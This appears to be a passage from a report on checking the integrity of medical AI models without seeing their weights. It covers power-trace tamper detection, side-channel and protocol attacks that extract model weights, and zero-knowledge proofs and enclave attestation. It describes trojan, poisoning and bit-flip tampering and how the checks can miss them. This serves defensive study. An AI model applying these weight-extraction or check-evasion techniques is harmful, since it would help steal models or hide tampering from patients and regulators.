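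The US Constitution limits a legislature's power to force disclosure of trade secrets, because they count as property and the government may have to pay for property it takes. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* concerned a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish data about pesticides. The Supreme Court held that publishing data Monsanto had submitted under an earlier promise of secrecy would be a taking, for which the company could seek compensation, but publishing data submitted after the law had removed that promise would not. As Hattingh explains, such cases depend largely on whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy.

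A regulator that wanted suppliers of medical AI to deposit integrity tests would therefore have a stronger legal position if it announced the rule before the suppliers applied for authorization. Keeping the tests confidential would also reduce its risk of losing in court, since a secret keeps most of its value when only a regulator has seen it.

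## Checking a device by its power use, without the owner's help

The scanner firm doesn't need anyone's permission to measure the electricity its device draws while the classifier runs. This power use changes when the weights change, and Paul and Zuzak built Michscan on that fact for cases where the model's owner is reluctant to cooperate. The firm records the device's power use while it still trusts the model, then compares later recordings with that baseline.

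### Why altered weights draw different power

A chip stores each number as a row of bits, and switching a bit between 0 and 1 takes a little energy. The chip therefore tends to draw more power when it replaces a number with one that differs from it in many bits. Engineers estimate this effect using either the Hamming weight of a number, which is how many of its bits are 1, or the Hamming distance between two numbers, which is how many of their bits differ.

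The earlier unit has weights 0.5 and −3 and receives the inputs 2 and 1. Its first multiplication is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which the common 32-bit format stores with seven bits set to 1. If a tamperer raises the weight to 0.6, the product becomes 1.2, which has 18 such bits. The unit still outputs zero, but the chip has done a different multiplication, and a recording of its power use at that moment might show the difference.

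These differences are small compared with the noise. Paul and Zuzak put a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line of an STM32F303RC, a small microcontroller, and measured the voltage drop across it 96 million times a second. From a single recording, called a trace, they could not tell a clean image classifier from a poisoned one. Averaging 150 traces made the difference visible, but running the model 150 times for every check would be slow.

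### From 500 traces to a template

To use fewer traces, Paul and Zuzak filter out most of the noise. The user picks one input at random and uses it for every check. On a device assumed to be clean, the user runs this input 500 times and splits the traces into their component frequencies. Apart from the constant supply voltage, all 500 traces had only one clear peak, at 225 kHz. Paul and Zuzak attribute this peak to the computation, because random noise would not peak in the same place every time. They then discard everything more than 1% away from that frequency.

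The argument isn't conclusive, since a steady peak could also come from another source, such as a voltage regulator. The filter is so narrow that it leaves something close to a single wave, so the comparison might depend mostly on small shifts in timing, which Paul and Zuzak don't examine. On other hardware, the user would have to find the right frequency again.

One filtered trace, chosen at random, becomes the template. The user then computes the Pearson correlation between the template a and each of the other 499 filtered traces b:

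r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(bₜ − b̄)²),

where the sums run over all the moments t in the recording, and ā and b̄ are the averages. The result is 1 if the two traces have exactly the same shape and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Even clean traces don't match perfectly, because the chip's temperature and other activity vary, so the 499 correlations give the user a picture of normal variation.

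To check the device later, the user runs the same input a few more times and correlates the new traces with the template. If someone has altered the model, the new correlations should be lower than the old ones.

### Ranking the traces

To decide whether they are low enough to matter, Paul and Zuzak use the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups of numbers by rank. Suppose five clean traces have correlations of 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.93 with the template, and five new ones have 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.79 and 0.87. Ordered from lowest to highest, the new traces take ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which add up to R = 16. With n₁ new traces and n₂ clean ones, the test computes

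U = n₁n₂ + n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 − R = 25 + 15 − 16 = 24.

U is the number of pairs in which the clean trace has the higher correlation. Here it is 24 out of 25. In the remaining pair, the new trace has a correlation of 0.87 and the clean trace 0.86. If nothing had changed, the new traces would be equally likely to take any five of the ten ranks. Only two of the 252 possible sets of five ranks add up to 16 or less, so a result this low would happen by chance 0.8% of the time.

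With five traces in each group, even the most extreme result would occur by chance about once in 252 checks, which is too often for a device that checks itself every hour. With a larger baseline of 499 clean traces, five new traces can fall among them in about 266 billion ways, so all five are very unlikely to rank at the bottom by chance.

The user chooses how small the probability must be before the check raises an alarm. Paul and Zuzak give their threshold as 10⁻⁵ in some places and 10⁻⁵% in others, which is a hundred times stricter. With hourly checks, the first would produce a false alarm about once in 11 years and the second about once in 1,100 years, if a clean device behaves the same way throughout its life.

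### The trial on four small models

Paul and Zuzak tested four models on the microcontroller: one that recognises spoken keywords, one that gives a yes-or-no answer about an image, and classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST digits. They made 100 altered versions of each model for each of three attacks. The trojan attack retrained the whole model, the poisoning attack retrained only the last layer, and the bit-flip attack changed four weights in that layer. They also ran 100 tests of each unaltered model.

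Recording only the last layer, they classified every case correctly with five traces, and again with ten. With three traces, they got many cases wrong. The table gives the number of correct results out of 100:

| Model, with three traces | Trojan | Poisoning | Bit flips | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords | 78 | 43 | 16 | 23 |
| Yes-or-no images | 61 | 52 | 27 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 84 | 77 | 15 | 46 |
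| MNIST digits | 59 | 47 | 9 | 74 |

The paper gives the total as 1,600 cases in one place and 3,200 in another. Four models with 400 cases each make 1,600, so the larger figure probably counts the tests with five and ten traces separately.

The errors in the last column are hard to explain. In a Mann-Whitney test, the threshold sets the rate of false alarms, however many traces the user takes. Using too few traces should make the check miss tampering, but a clean model should still almost never fail. Yet clean models failed between 26% and 77% of the time. Drift in the clean device since the baseline probably doesn't explain this, because it should have caused at least as many false alarms with five traces, and there were none. Until someone explains the failures, the promised false-alarm rate deserves some caution. By itself, a run of 400 tests of clean models without a false alarm is compatible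 with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, or 65 false alarms a year with hourly checks.

Paul and Zuzak also altered the second layer of the digit classifier 300 times, changing the whole layer, one weight or a single bit. They detected every change with five traces, whether they recorded that layer or any later one. They conclude that recording the last layer is enough, because any tampering that affects the model's answer must also affect that layer.

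That holds only for the input being run. Any one input leaves many weights inactive, and if the altered weight is among them, the last layer computes the same numbers as before. The second layer of the digit classifier is convolutional, so it applies each weight across the whole image, and a change is likely to be noticed. A single flipped bit in an early fully connected layer could be easier to miss. The firm could reduce this risk by recording every layer or by keeping several test inputs, each with its own template.

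### What the check needs from the firm

Two chips of the same type draw slightly different power, so every device needs its own template. A firm with 1,000 scanners would have to record 500,000 traces before shipping the scanners. For each later check, it would need physical access to the scanner or a sensor built into it. Cloud customers can't use the method because no provider gives them detailed enough power readings.

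In the trial, the microcontroller sent a signal before and after each layer so the traces could be aligned. The scanner firm cannot add such signals to a sealed component. Paul and Zuzak suggest starting the recording when the test input arrives, or using software that finds recognisable patterns in the trace, but they did neither in the trial. They also assume that the device runs nothing besides the model, which may not be true of a medical scanner.

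An alarm means only that the power use has changed. The cause could be a failing part, a hotter room, or the outside repair in the firm's two-year history. Every legitimate update also changes the power use, so after each one the firm has to record a new template and again assume that the model is sound.

Because of this assumption, Michscan's users must still trust the owner to supply a good model. The owner can't rig the test, because it never sees the input or the template. But if it shipped a trojaned or inferior model, the template describes that model, and the check will keep passing it. Paul and Zuzak rely on audit trails and signed model files to rule this out, but a signature only proves that the file came from the owner, who could have signed a bad model.

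### Reading weights from the same signal

Michscan does not require the owner to disclose anything, but the power signal it uses also carries information about the weights. Researchers have used power traces since the 1990s to steal secret keys from devices such as smart cards. The usual method, correlation power analysis, also works on neural networks.

Suppose a weight is a whole number, either 3 or 5, and the attacker can choose the input. The chip multiplies the two, and its power use depends on how many bits of the product are 1:

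| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Bits set to 1 | Product if the weight is 5 | Bits set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 25 | 3 |
| 11 | 33 | 2 | 55 | 5 |

If the power use rises for the second input and falls back for the third, the weight is probably 3. A real attacker tries thousands of candidate values and keeps the one whose predicted power use correlates best with the measured traces. The attacker then works through the network layer by layer, as in the query attacks.

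In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues applied this to an 8-bit AVR and a 32-bit ARM microcontroller. They counted the layers and units from patterns in the traces, identified each layer's activation function from its timing, and estimated weights to within about 0.01. Once they knew a network, they could also reconstruct its input from a single trace. In a skin scanner, that input would be a patient's photograph.

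Larger chips also reveal their models' structure. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on a Xilinx accelerator in which convolutional layers produced repeating peaks and ReLU produced sharp spikes. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia and Xiao, 2021), a $3 magnetic sensor on a graphics processor's power cable revealed a network's detailed layout. The query attacks described earlier require the copyist to know the architecture, but someone who holds the device can learn it from such measurements, so keeping it secret offers little protection against them.

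The attack most similar to the Michscan trial targeted the same family of chips. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one weight, 1.43, from an STM32F303. They first recorded 50,000 power traces with random known weights to learn how the chip's power use depends on each product. They then recovered the unknown weight 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more. The wrong candidates that were hardest to rule out were fractions such as half or a quarter of the true weight, because halving a number changes only its exponent bits.

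This was the easiest weight to attack, because in the first step of the run the chip multiplies it by an input the attacker chooses. Fillo and colleagues also did their practice runs on the same board they later attacked. The scanner firm cannot reprogram its sealed component, but it could buy another chip of the same type and practise on that. Nobody has shown how well the results would carry over from one chip to another.

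In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues combined a physical measurement with queries that return only a label. They used an electromagnetic probe on an STM32F767ZI microcontroller to tell whether a chosen ReLU unit was on or off. The copyist can then find the unit's switching point by binary search instead of following the decision boundary until it bends. A copy of a 5,234-parameter image classifier agreed with the original on 88.4% of test photographs, and a copy of a 1.7-million-parameter network agreed on 93.2%.

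Those copies were made assuming that every reading was correct, but a single real trace gave the right state only 85.9% of the time. At that rate, only 0.2% of searches would avoid an error, since each takes about 40 readings. Taking a majority vote over 13 traces for each reading raises the share of error-free searches to 96%, but would require about five million traces for the small classifier. Like the query attacks, the search needs finer inputs than ordinary photographs allow.

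Graphics processors are harder to attack because they do many multiplications at once. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a two-layer network on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano by holding a probe over the bare chip and setting most inputs to zero. They also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090 running a small Llama model, from a metre away and through glass. They assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to pick the eighth from 5,106 candidates. After two million traces, the right value ranked first in one part of the model, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They do not consider the long-distance attack practical yet.

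### Why a whole network is harder

Copying a whole model is much harder than recovering a few of its weights. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a key from AES, a standard cipher, but could not recover every weight of a 550,000-weight photograph classifier exactly, even with 150,000 traces.

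Rounding is one reason. A layer adds up many products, and when the running total is large, a slightly different weight may not change the rounded total. The chip then handles the same bits for both weights, so no measurement can tell them apart. Deeper layers are also harder to attack because the numbers reaching them vary less from one input to the next.

A thief rarely needs exact weights, though. Qaiss and colleagues also counted the noise-free traces needed for a copy that is as accurate as the original:

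| Network | Layers | Weights | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

The number of traces needed rises quickly with noise. Qaiss and colleagues measured noise on a scale where 1 equals the effect of one extra bit being 1. At a noise level of 4, copying the small classifier took about 200,000 traces, and at 16, 800,000 were not enough. They estimated the noise in *BarraCUDA* (2023), an earlier attack on a small graphics processor, at about 850. In a simulation at that level, 12 million traces recovered 34% of a trained network's first-layer weights and under 2% of its second-layer weights.

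### Could the scanner firm extract the model?

The firm would have suitable equipment. Paul and Zuzak sampled the voltage more than three times as fast as Fillo and colleagues did on the same type of chip. But the traces from the integrity check would be of little use for extraction, because they all come from one input. In the table of products above, a firm that used only the input 1 could not tell a weight of 3 from a weight of 5, however many traces it took. The integrity check would also have recorded only the last layer, while an extraction has to start with the first.

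However, the firm could also record other inputs and layers. It has plenty of skin photographs, and Qaiss and colleagues found that realistic images reveal weights much better than random noise does. Measurements of a microcontroller are also far less noisy than those of a graphics processor. At one of the moments Fillo and colleagues used, the noise was two to three times the effect of a single bit, which is below the level of 4 at which the simulated attack needed 200,000 traces. If each run took a second, the firm could collect that many in a little over two days. Collecting the baseline for Michscan would take about eight minutes at the same rate.

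That comparison is rough because Fillo and colleagues' chip did its multiplications in software, in many small steps, which may have made the signal unusually clear, and because the simulation used a different number format. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from such a device. With current methods, making an approximate copy of a small model on a microcontroller seems feasible to me, but recovering a large one exactly does not. Partial recovery would still help someone copy a model. Qaiss and colleagues found that keeping the recovered early layers reduced the number of labelled images needed to train the rest.

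The owner took on this risk when it sold the firm a physical device, and refusing to supply test cases doesn't reduce it. The owner can, however, make the chip's power use harder to interpret. Horvath et al. and Coqueret et al. both suggest masking, which combines each number with a fresh random one during the calculation, and shuffling, which changes the order of the calculations on every run. Either would make the power use vary between runs even when the input and weights stay the same. Michscan relies on power use being similar across those runs, so either defense would probably disable the check too.

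## Proofs and protected hardware that hide the weights

Michscan only compares a model with its own earlier state, so the scanner firm can't use it to check whether the owner delivered the promised model. The firm can check this with zero-knowledge proofs or secure enclaves if the owner first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights that ties the owner to them without revealing them. Whoever runs the model then supplies evidence that its answers came from the committed weights.

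A plain hash does not work for hosted models because nothing links it to the computation that produced the answers. A zero-knowledge proof provides that link mathematically, while an enclave relies on a signature from the chip.

### A proof for one unit

Take a unit with the secret weights 3 and 5 and no bias. The scanner firm sends it the inputs 2 and 4, and the component returns

3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

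The firm wants to confirm that 26 came from the committed weights. The proof uses only whole numbers, and after each step both sides divide the result by a fixed prime and keep the remainder. If the prime is 101, 122 becomes 21.

The owner committed to the list (3, 5) on the day of delivery. With the kind of commitment the owner used, anyone who has the commitments to two lists can compute the commitment to their sum, or to a multiple of either, without seeing the lists. The owner mixed in a secret random number so that the firm can't find the weights by checking guesses against the commitment.

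To prove its answer, the component picks two random numbers, say 40 and 77, as a mask for the weights. It sends the firm a commitment to the mask and the result of running the inputs through it, 40 × 2 + 77 × 4 = 388, which becomes 85. The firm replies with a random number of its own, say 9. The component multiplies the weights by 9, adds the mask and sends back

(40 + 9 × 3, 77 + 9 × 5) = (67, 122), which becomes (67, 21).

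The firm checks that this list matches the commitment it computes from the other two. It also applies 67 and 21 as weights to the inputs and compares the remainder of the result with that of 85 + 9 × 26. Both remainders are 16, so the proof passes.

The firm has learned nothing about the weights except that they give 26. The weights 1 and 6 also give 26, and with a mask of 58 and 68 they would have produced the same numbers.

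Suppose a tamperer changes the first weight to 4, and the component returns 28. If the component no longer holds the original weights, it can't produce a list that fits the commitment. If it kept a copy, it can pass the commitment check, but it can pass the other check only by guessing the firm's 9 in advance, which works once in 101 times. Real systems use far larger numbers. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³ for a system that proves the answers of language models.

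Most recent systems also need no exchange of messages. The prover computes the challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

### From one unit to a network

In a whole network, only the final answer is public, so the prover also has to commit to the output of every layer. Many current systems check the multiplications with a protocol called sumcheck, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. In each round, the checker sends a random number, which reduces the prover's claim about a long sum to a claim about a sum with half as many terms, so a sum of 1,048,576 products takes 20 rounds.

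ReLU is harder because it compares numbers instead of adding or multiplying them. The prover commits to a table of all valid input-output pairs, such as (−1, 0) and (26, 26), and shows that every pair it used is in the table.

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) handles only networks that consist entirely of additions and multiplications. This rules out ReLU and max-pooling, so each unit has to apply a polynomial, such as squaring its sum. Its three- and four-layer networks still reached 99.4% accuracy on handwritten digits and 75.22% on a speech task. SafetyNets is an interactive proof and doesn't hide the weights. It suits an owner who sends their own model to an untrusted cloud, because the owner already knows the weights.

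### What a proof costs

According to figures Xia and colleagues collected, zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for the proof and 2.4 seconds for the check on a 7-billion-weight Llama model.

Provers have become much faster since. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a Llama model with 400 billion weights. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only part of its network for each token, and FlashProve's work grows with that part. Attestable, a start-up, and Solberg's Sable also appeared in 2026:

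| System | Weights in the model | Tokens proved per second | Size of one proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | yes |
| Attestable, 2026 | 31 billion | 53 | 4.6 to 8.3 MB | yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB | no |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion, about 17 billion per token | 111 | 18.8 MB | yes |

Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures closely, because the hardware, input lengths and levels of security differ. FlashProve's speed is for 24 requests at once. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the system proves 17 tokens a second with a single request, so 1,024 tokens take about a minute. *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (Infobae, 2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

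The 111 tokens also include the prompt. In the main benchmark, each proof checked just one new token at the end of a 1,024-token window. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to the speed, but Solberg points out that this option applies a looser test to each token.

Proving remains expensive for the host. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's GPU cost at 72 to 94 times that of running the model normally. The user can check a proof in 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor, without a GPU. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs 6.4 cents.

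The host doesn't have to prove every answer, because FlashProve makes its proofs after the reply and a user could demand them for only a few answers. At 72 times the normal cost, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to the host's GPU bill. If the host gave a tenth of its answers with a cheaper model, the user would catch it after ten demands on average, or about 10,000 answers. The user should choose which answers to check only after receiving them, so that the host can't use the real model only for the ones it has to prove.

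Proofs for small models are fast enough to run without a GPU. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves an answer from GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a server processor. An ordinary image classifier might take about as long, but this is a rough guess because the two kinds of network are so different. If the scanner could send its proof work to a server that the owner controls, one proof a night would take almost none of the server's time.

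### What stays public and what has to change

A checker has to know which calculation a proof covers, so the owner usually publishes the number format and the architecture, including the size of each layer. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the weights and the input secret, but the checker receives a hash for every layer and can therefore count the layers. FlashProve also hides the weights but not the architecture. Revealing the architecture would be a real disclosure to the scanner firm, because the label-only extraction attacks all started from a known architecture.

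The owner also has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Most models use floating-point numbers, whose sums can vary slightly with the order in which a processor adds them, and a proof needs one exact result. The host then has to serve the converted version.

The conversion affects the answers. In Solberg's test on a 32-billion-weight model, the converted version and the original agreed on the likeliest next token 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at 6.8%, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout if the disagreements were independent. This helps explain Ticong's report that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version of the model matched FlashProve's version at every position. The changed answers are not necessarily worse, though. On two other models,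 Solberg found that the conversion changed scores on general-knowledge and mathematics tests by at most 1.7 percentage points.

As with a watermark, the lesion classifier's owner would do best to convert the model before seeking authorization. Compressing the weights as well would save little proving time. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) cut the weights of a small GPT-2 model from 16 bits to 8, and the average proving time fell only from 104.5 to 102.7 seconds.

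### Proofs that give the weights away

A proof can be convincing without being zero-knowledge. Sable commits to the weights by encoding them with some redundancy and hashing the result piece by piece. For each proof, the prover must reveal some randomly chosen pieces of the encoding. Each number in them is a sum of weights multiplied by known factors, so it gives the user one linear equation in the weights, just as a boundary point does for a linear model.

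Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is about 1.7 million equations per proof. A popular service that issued one proof a second would reveal all its model's weights in just over five hours. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public. An owner testing its own model on someone else's servers could also use it if it kept the proofs private.

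The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has a similar problem. The host commits to the values inside the network in 5.8 milliseconds and opens a small random part of them. The user can check this part in about 12 milliseconds, far faster than with zkLLM. But if the user doesn't have the weights, the host has to include the ones needed for the check, which doubles the proof to about 3.4 MB.

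FlashProve hides the opened pieces with random numbers, but one commitment covers only 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests. The owner then has to make a new commitment, which takes 39 minutes. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a related design, aims to hide the weights no matter how many proofs the host issues. It also pads every proof to about 8.4 MB, so the length reveals nothing. The time a proof takes could still reveal something about the weights. According to Infobae, Anthropic acknowledged this risk but did not address it in its prototype.

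### Attestation by a secure enclave

An enclave provides a signature instead of a mathematical proof. In Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, attestation amounts to a certificate that something came from software with a certain hash.

Suppose a cloud provider runs the lesion classifier in an enclave. The processor loads the inference program into protected memory and hashes it, a step engineers call measurement. The program then loads the weights and hashes those too. When a photograph arrives, the program classifies it and hashes both the photograph and the answer. The processor signs all four hashes with a key built into the chip and certified by the manufacturer.

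The scanner firm checks the manufacturer's certificate, then the chip's signature, and compares the hash of the weights with the one the owner published at delivery. It never sees the weights. Someone also has to read the inference program, because it could load and hash the right weights but use different ones to produce its answers. The owner can publish the program or show it to an auditor the firm trusts.

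A bit flip could also occur after the program has hashed the weights. The attestation would then be out of date unless the hardware checks its memory for changes or the program hashes the weights again. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because it covers the calculation behind each answer.

Large models also need a graphics processor (GPU). In the system Asokan describes for them, the Nvidia H100 attests to its own configuration, and the main processor includes that attestation in its report. The checker can then confirm that the GPU is genuine and that the program used it.

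Attestation adds little to the running time of long jobs. On an H100 with models of roughly four to eight billion weights, attesting a test of the model added 0.12% to 2.6% when the test data fitted in memory, and up to about 10% when the program read it from disk. Attesting that one model was a compressed version of another added 4.7%. These figures cover the hashing and signing, but not any slowdown from running the GPU in its protected mode. Even so, they are far below FlashProve's factor of 72 or more.

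Owners have their own reasons to use this hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect both model weights and users' data. An owner that already runs its model in an enclave could offer attestations with very little extra work.

Protected hardware is weakest against attackers with physical access. In attacks that researchers published in 2025 and 2026, the attacker typically attaches equipment to a server and reads or alters the data passing between the processor and its memory. The most serious attacks recover a key that signs attestations. With such a key, a host could run a model that costs less to run and sign a statement that it was running the one it had committed to. Nvidia's stated guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

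An attestation is therefore good evidence when the attacker is an intruder who breaks in over a network, but much weaker evidence when the host is willing to attack its own machines. In the scanner example, the risk falls mainly on the model's owner. The firm has no reason to forge a report to itself, but it has the device on its premises and could attack the enclave to get the weights.

### Secrecy protocols that leaked

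Secure inference lets a clinic use the lesion classifier without showing its photographs to anyone, while the owner keeps the weights secret. In one common design, the clinic encrypts the photograph and the owner's server multiplies the encrypted numbers by its weights. Before each ReLU, the server subtracts a random number from each unit's sum and sends the clinic the difference. The two then compute the ReLU together, with the clinic holding the difference and the server holding the random number.

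Chen and Fan found that this arrangement lets a dishonest customer read the weights. A customer who adds 0.5 to its own part raises the hidden sum by 0.5, and the server can't detect the change. The customer first finds an input for which two classes tie, so that any disturbance shows in the label. Suppose a unit's hidden sum is −1. Adding 0.5 leaves it negative, so the ReLU still outputs zero and the tie holds. Adding 1.2 makes the sum positive and breaks the tie. The customer tries values in between and finds that the tie breaks at 1, so the sum must have been −1.

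For a positive sum, the customer subtracts a number before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. A hidden sum of 1.7 comes out unchanged as long as the number is no larger than 1.7. If the customer subtracts 2, the ReLU outputs zero, and adding 2 back gives 2 instead of 1.7, which breaks the tie.

Once the customer can read these sums, it can work out the weights. On the image classifier ResNet-18, the attack needed fewer than 50 queries per weight and had an average error below 0.03%. For 11 million weights, that is still up to 550 million queries. The customer can attack each layer separately, so errors don't build up with depth as they do in ordinary extraction.

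The protocol's security guarantee held only if both sides followed the rules. Chen and Fan recommend protocols that stay secure even when the customer cheats. Those protocols were slower when they wrote, but the gap was narrowing.

Sperling and Kulkarni (*SONNI*, 2025) found a leak in a similar system where the owner sends its encrypted weights to an outside host. The customer needs the owner's help to decrypt each result, but the owner can't see what it is helping to decrypt. A host working with a dishonest customer can therefore return the encrypted weights in place of the result, and the owner will unknowingly help decrypt them. To prevent this, they propose that the owner hide a few calculations with known answers among the customer's data and help with decryption only if those answers are correct.

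### The same model, a tested model and a good model

A valid proof or attestation shows that the committed model produced a given answer, but not that the model is accurate or that it was free of trojans when the owner committed to it.

Asokan distinguishes a proof of inference, which links an answer to a model, from a proof of evaluation, which links a test score to a model. Suppose an enclave runs the lesion classifier on 10,000 photographs and signs a report containing a hash of the weights, a hash of the photographs and the score, 94%. If the scanner's attestations contain the same hash of the weights, the firm knows that it has the model that was tested. If the owner compressed the model after the test, the hashes will differ, and a further attestation can show only that the new model was derived from the tested one.

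Whether a score of 94% makes the classifier good depends on the test photographs. If nearly all of them showed light skin, the classifier might miss melanomas on dark skin, and no signature would reveal it, so someone has to judge whether the photographs are representative of the patients.

Hiding the weights doesn't stop a customer from copying the model by querying it, because a copyist learns as much from each answer with a proof as without one. Proofs can even interfere with defences against copying. An owner may deliberately give wrong answers near the decision boundary, or quietly weaken its answers to suspected copyists, but it can't prove those answers unless the committed model includes the changes.

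### How the methods compare with test cases

| | Test cases | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner discloses | inputs chosen using the model, with their answers | a commitment, the architecture and the number format | a hash of the weights, and the inference program to whoever reviews it |
| Cost | usually seconds to make each test, and a few queries to run them | 72 to 94 times normal GPU use for the answers proved, and a model converted to whole numbers | suitable hardware, and from under 1% to about 10% more time to attest a model test |
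| Whom the user must trust | whoever chose the tests | whoever wrote and reviewed the checking software | the chip's manufacturer, the program's reviewer and anyone with physical access |
| Strength of the evidence | statistical, and some alterations pass | near certainty for each answer proved | strong for each attested answer, unless someone has broken the hardware |

A mistake in the checking software could let false proofs through. FlashProve comes with a slow checker and a fast one. Its developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the slow checker accepts only what the protocol's security theorem covers. The fast checker, written in C++, has no such proof, but it agreed with the slow one on every test, according to Help Net Security.

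An owner could rig either method, much as it could rig test cases, by secretly updating the model before making its commitment. A regulator could prevent this by recording the commitment when it authorizes the device. The scanner firm could then check its component against that record, and the owner would not have to show its weights to the firm or the regulator.
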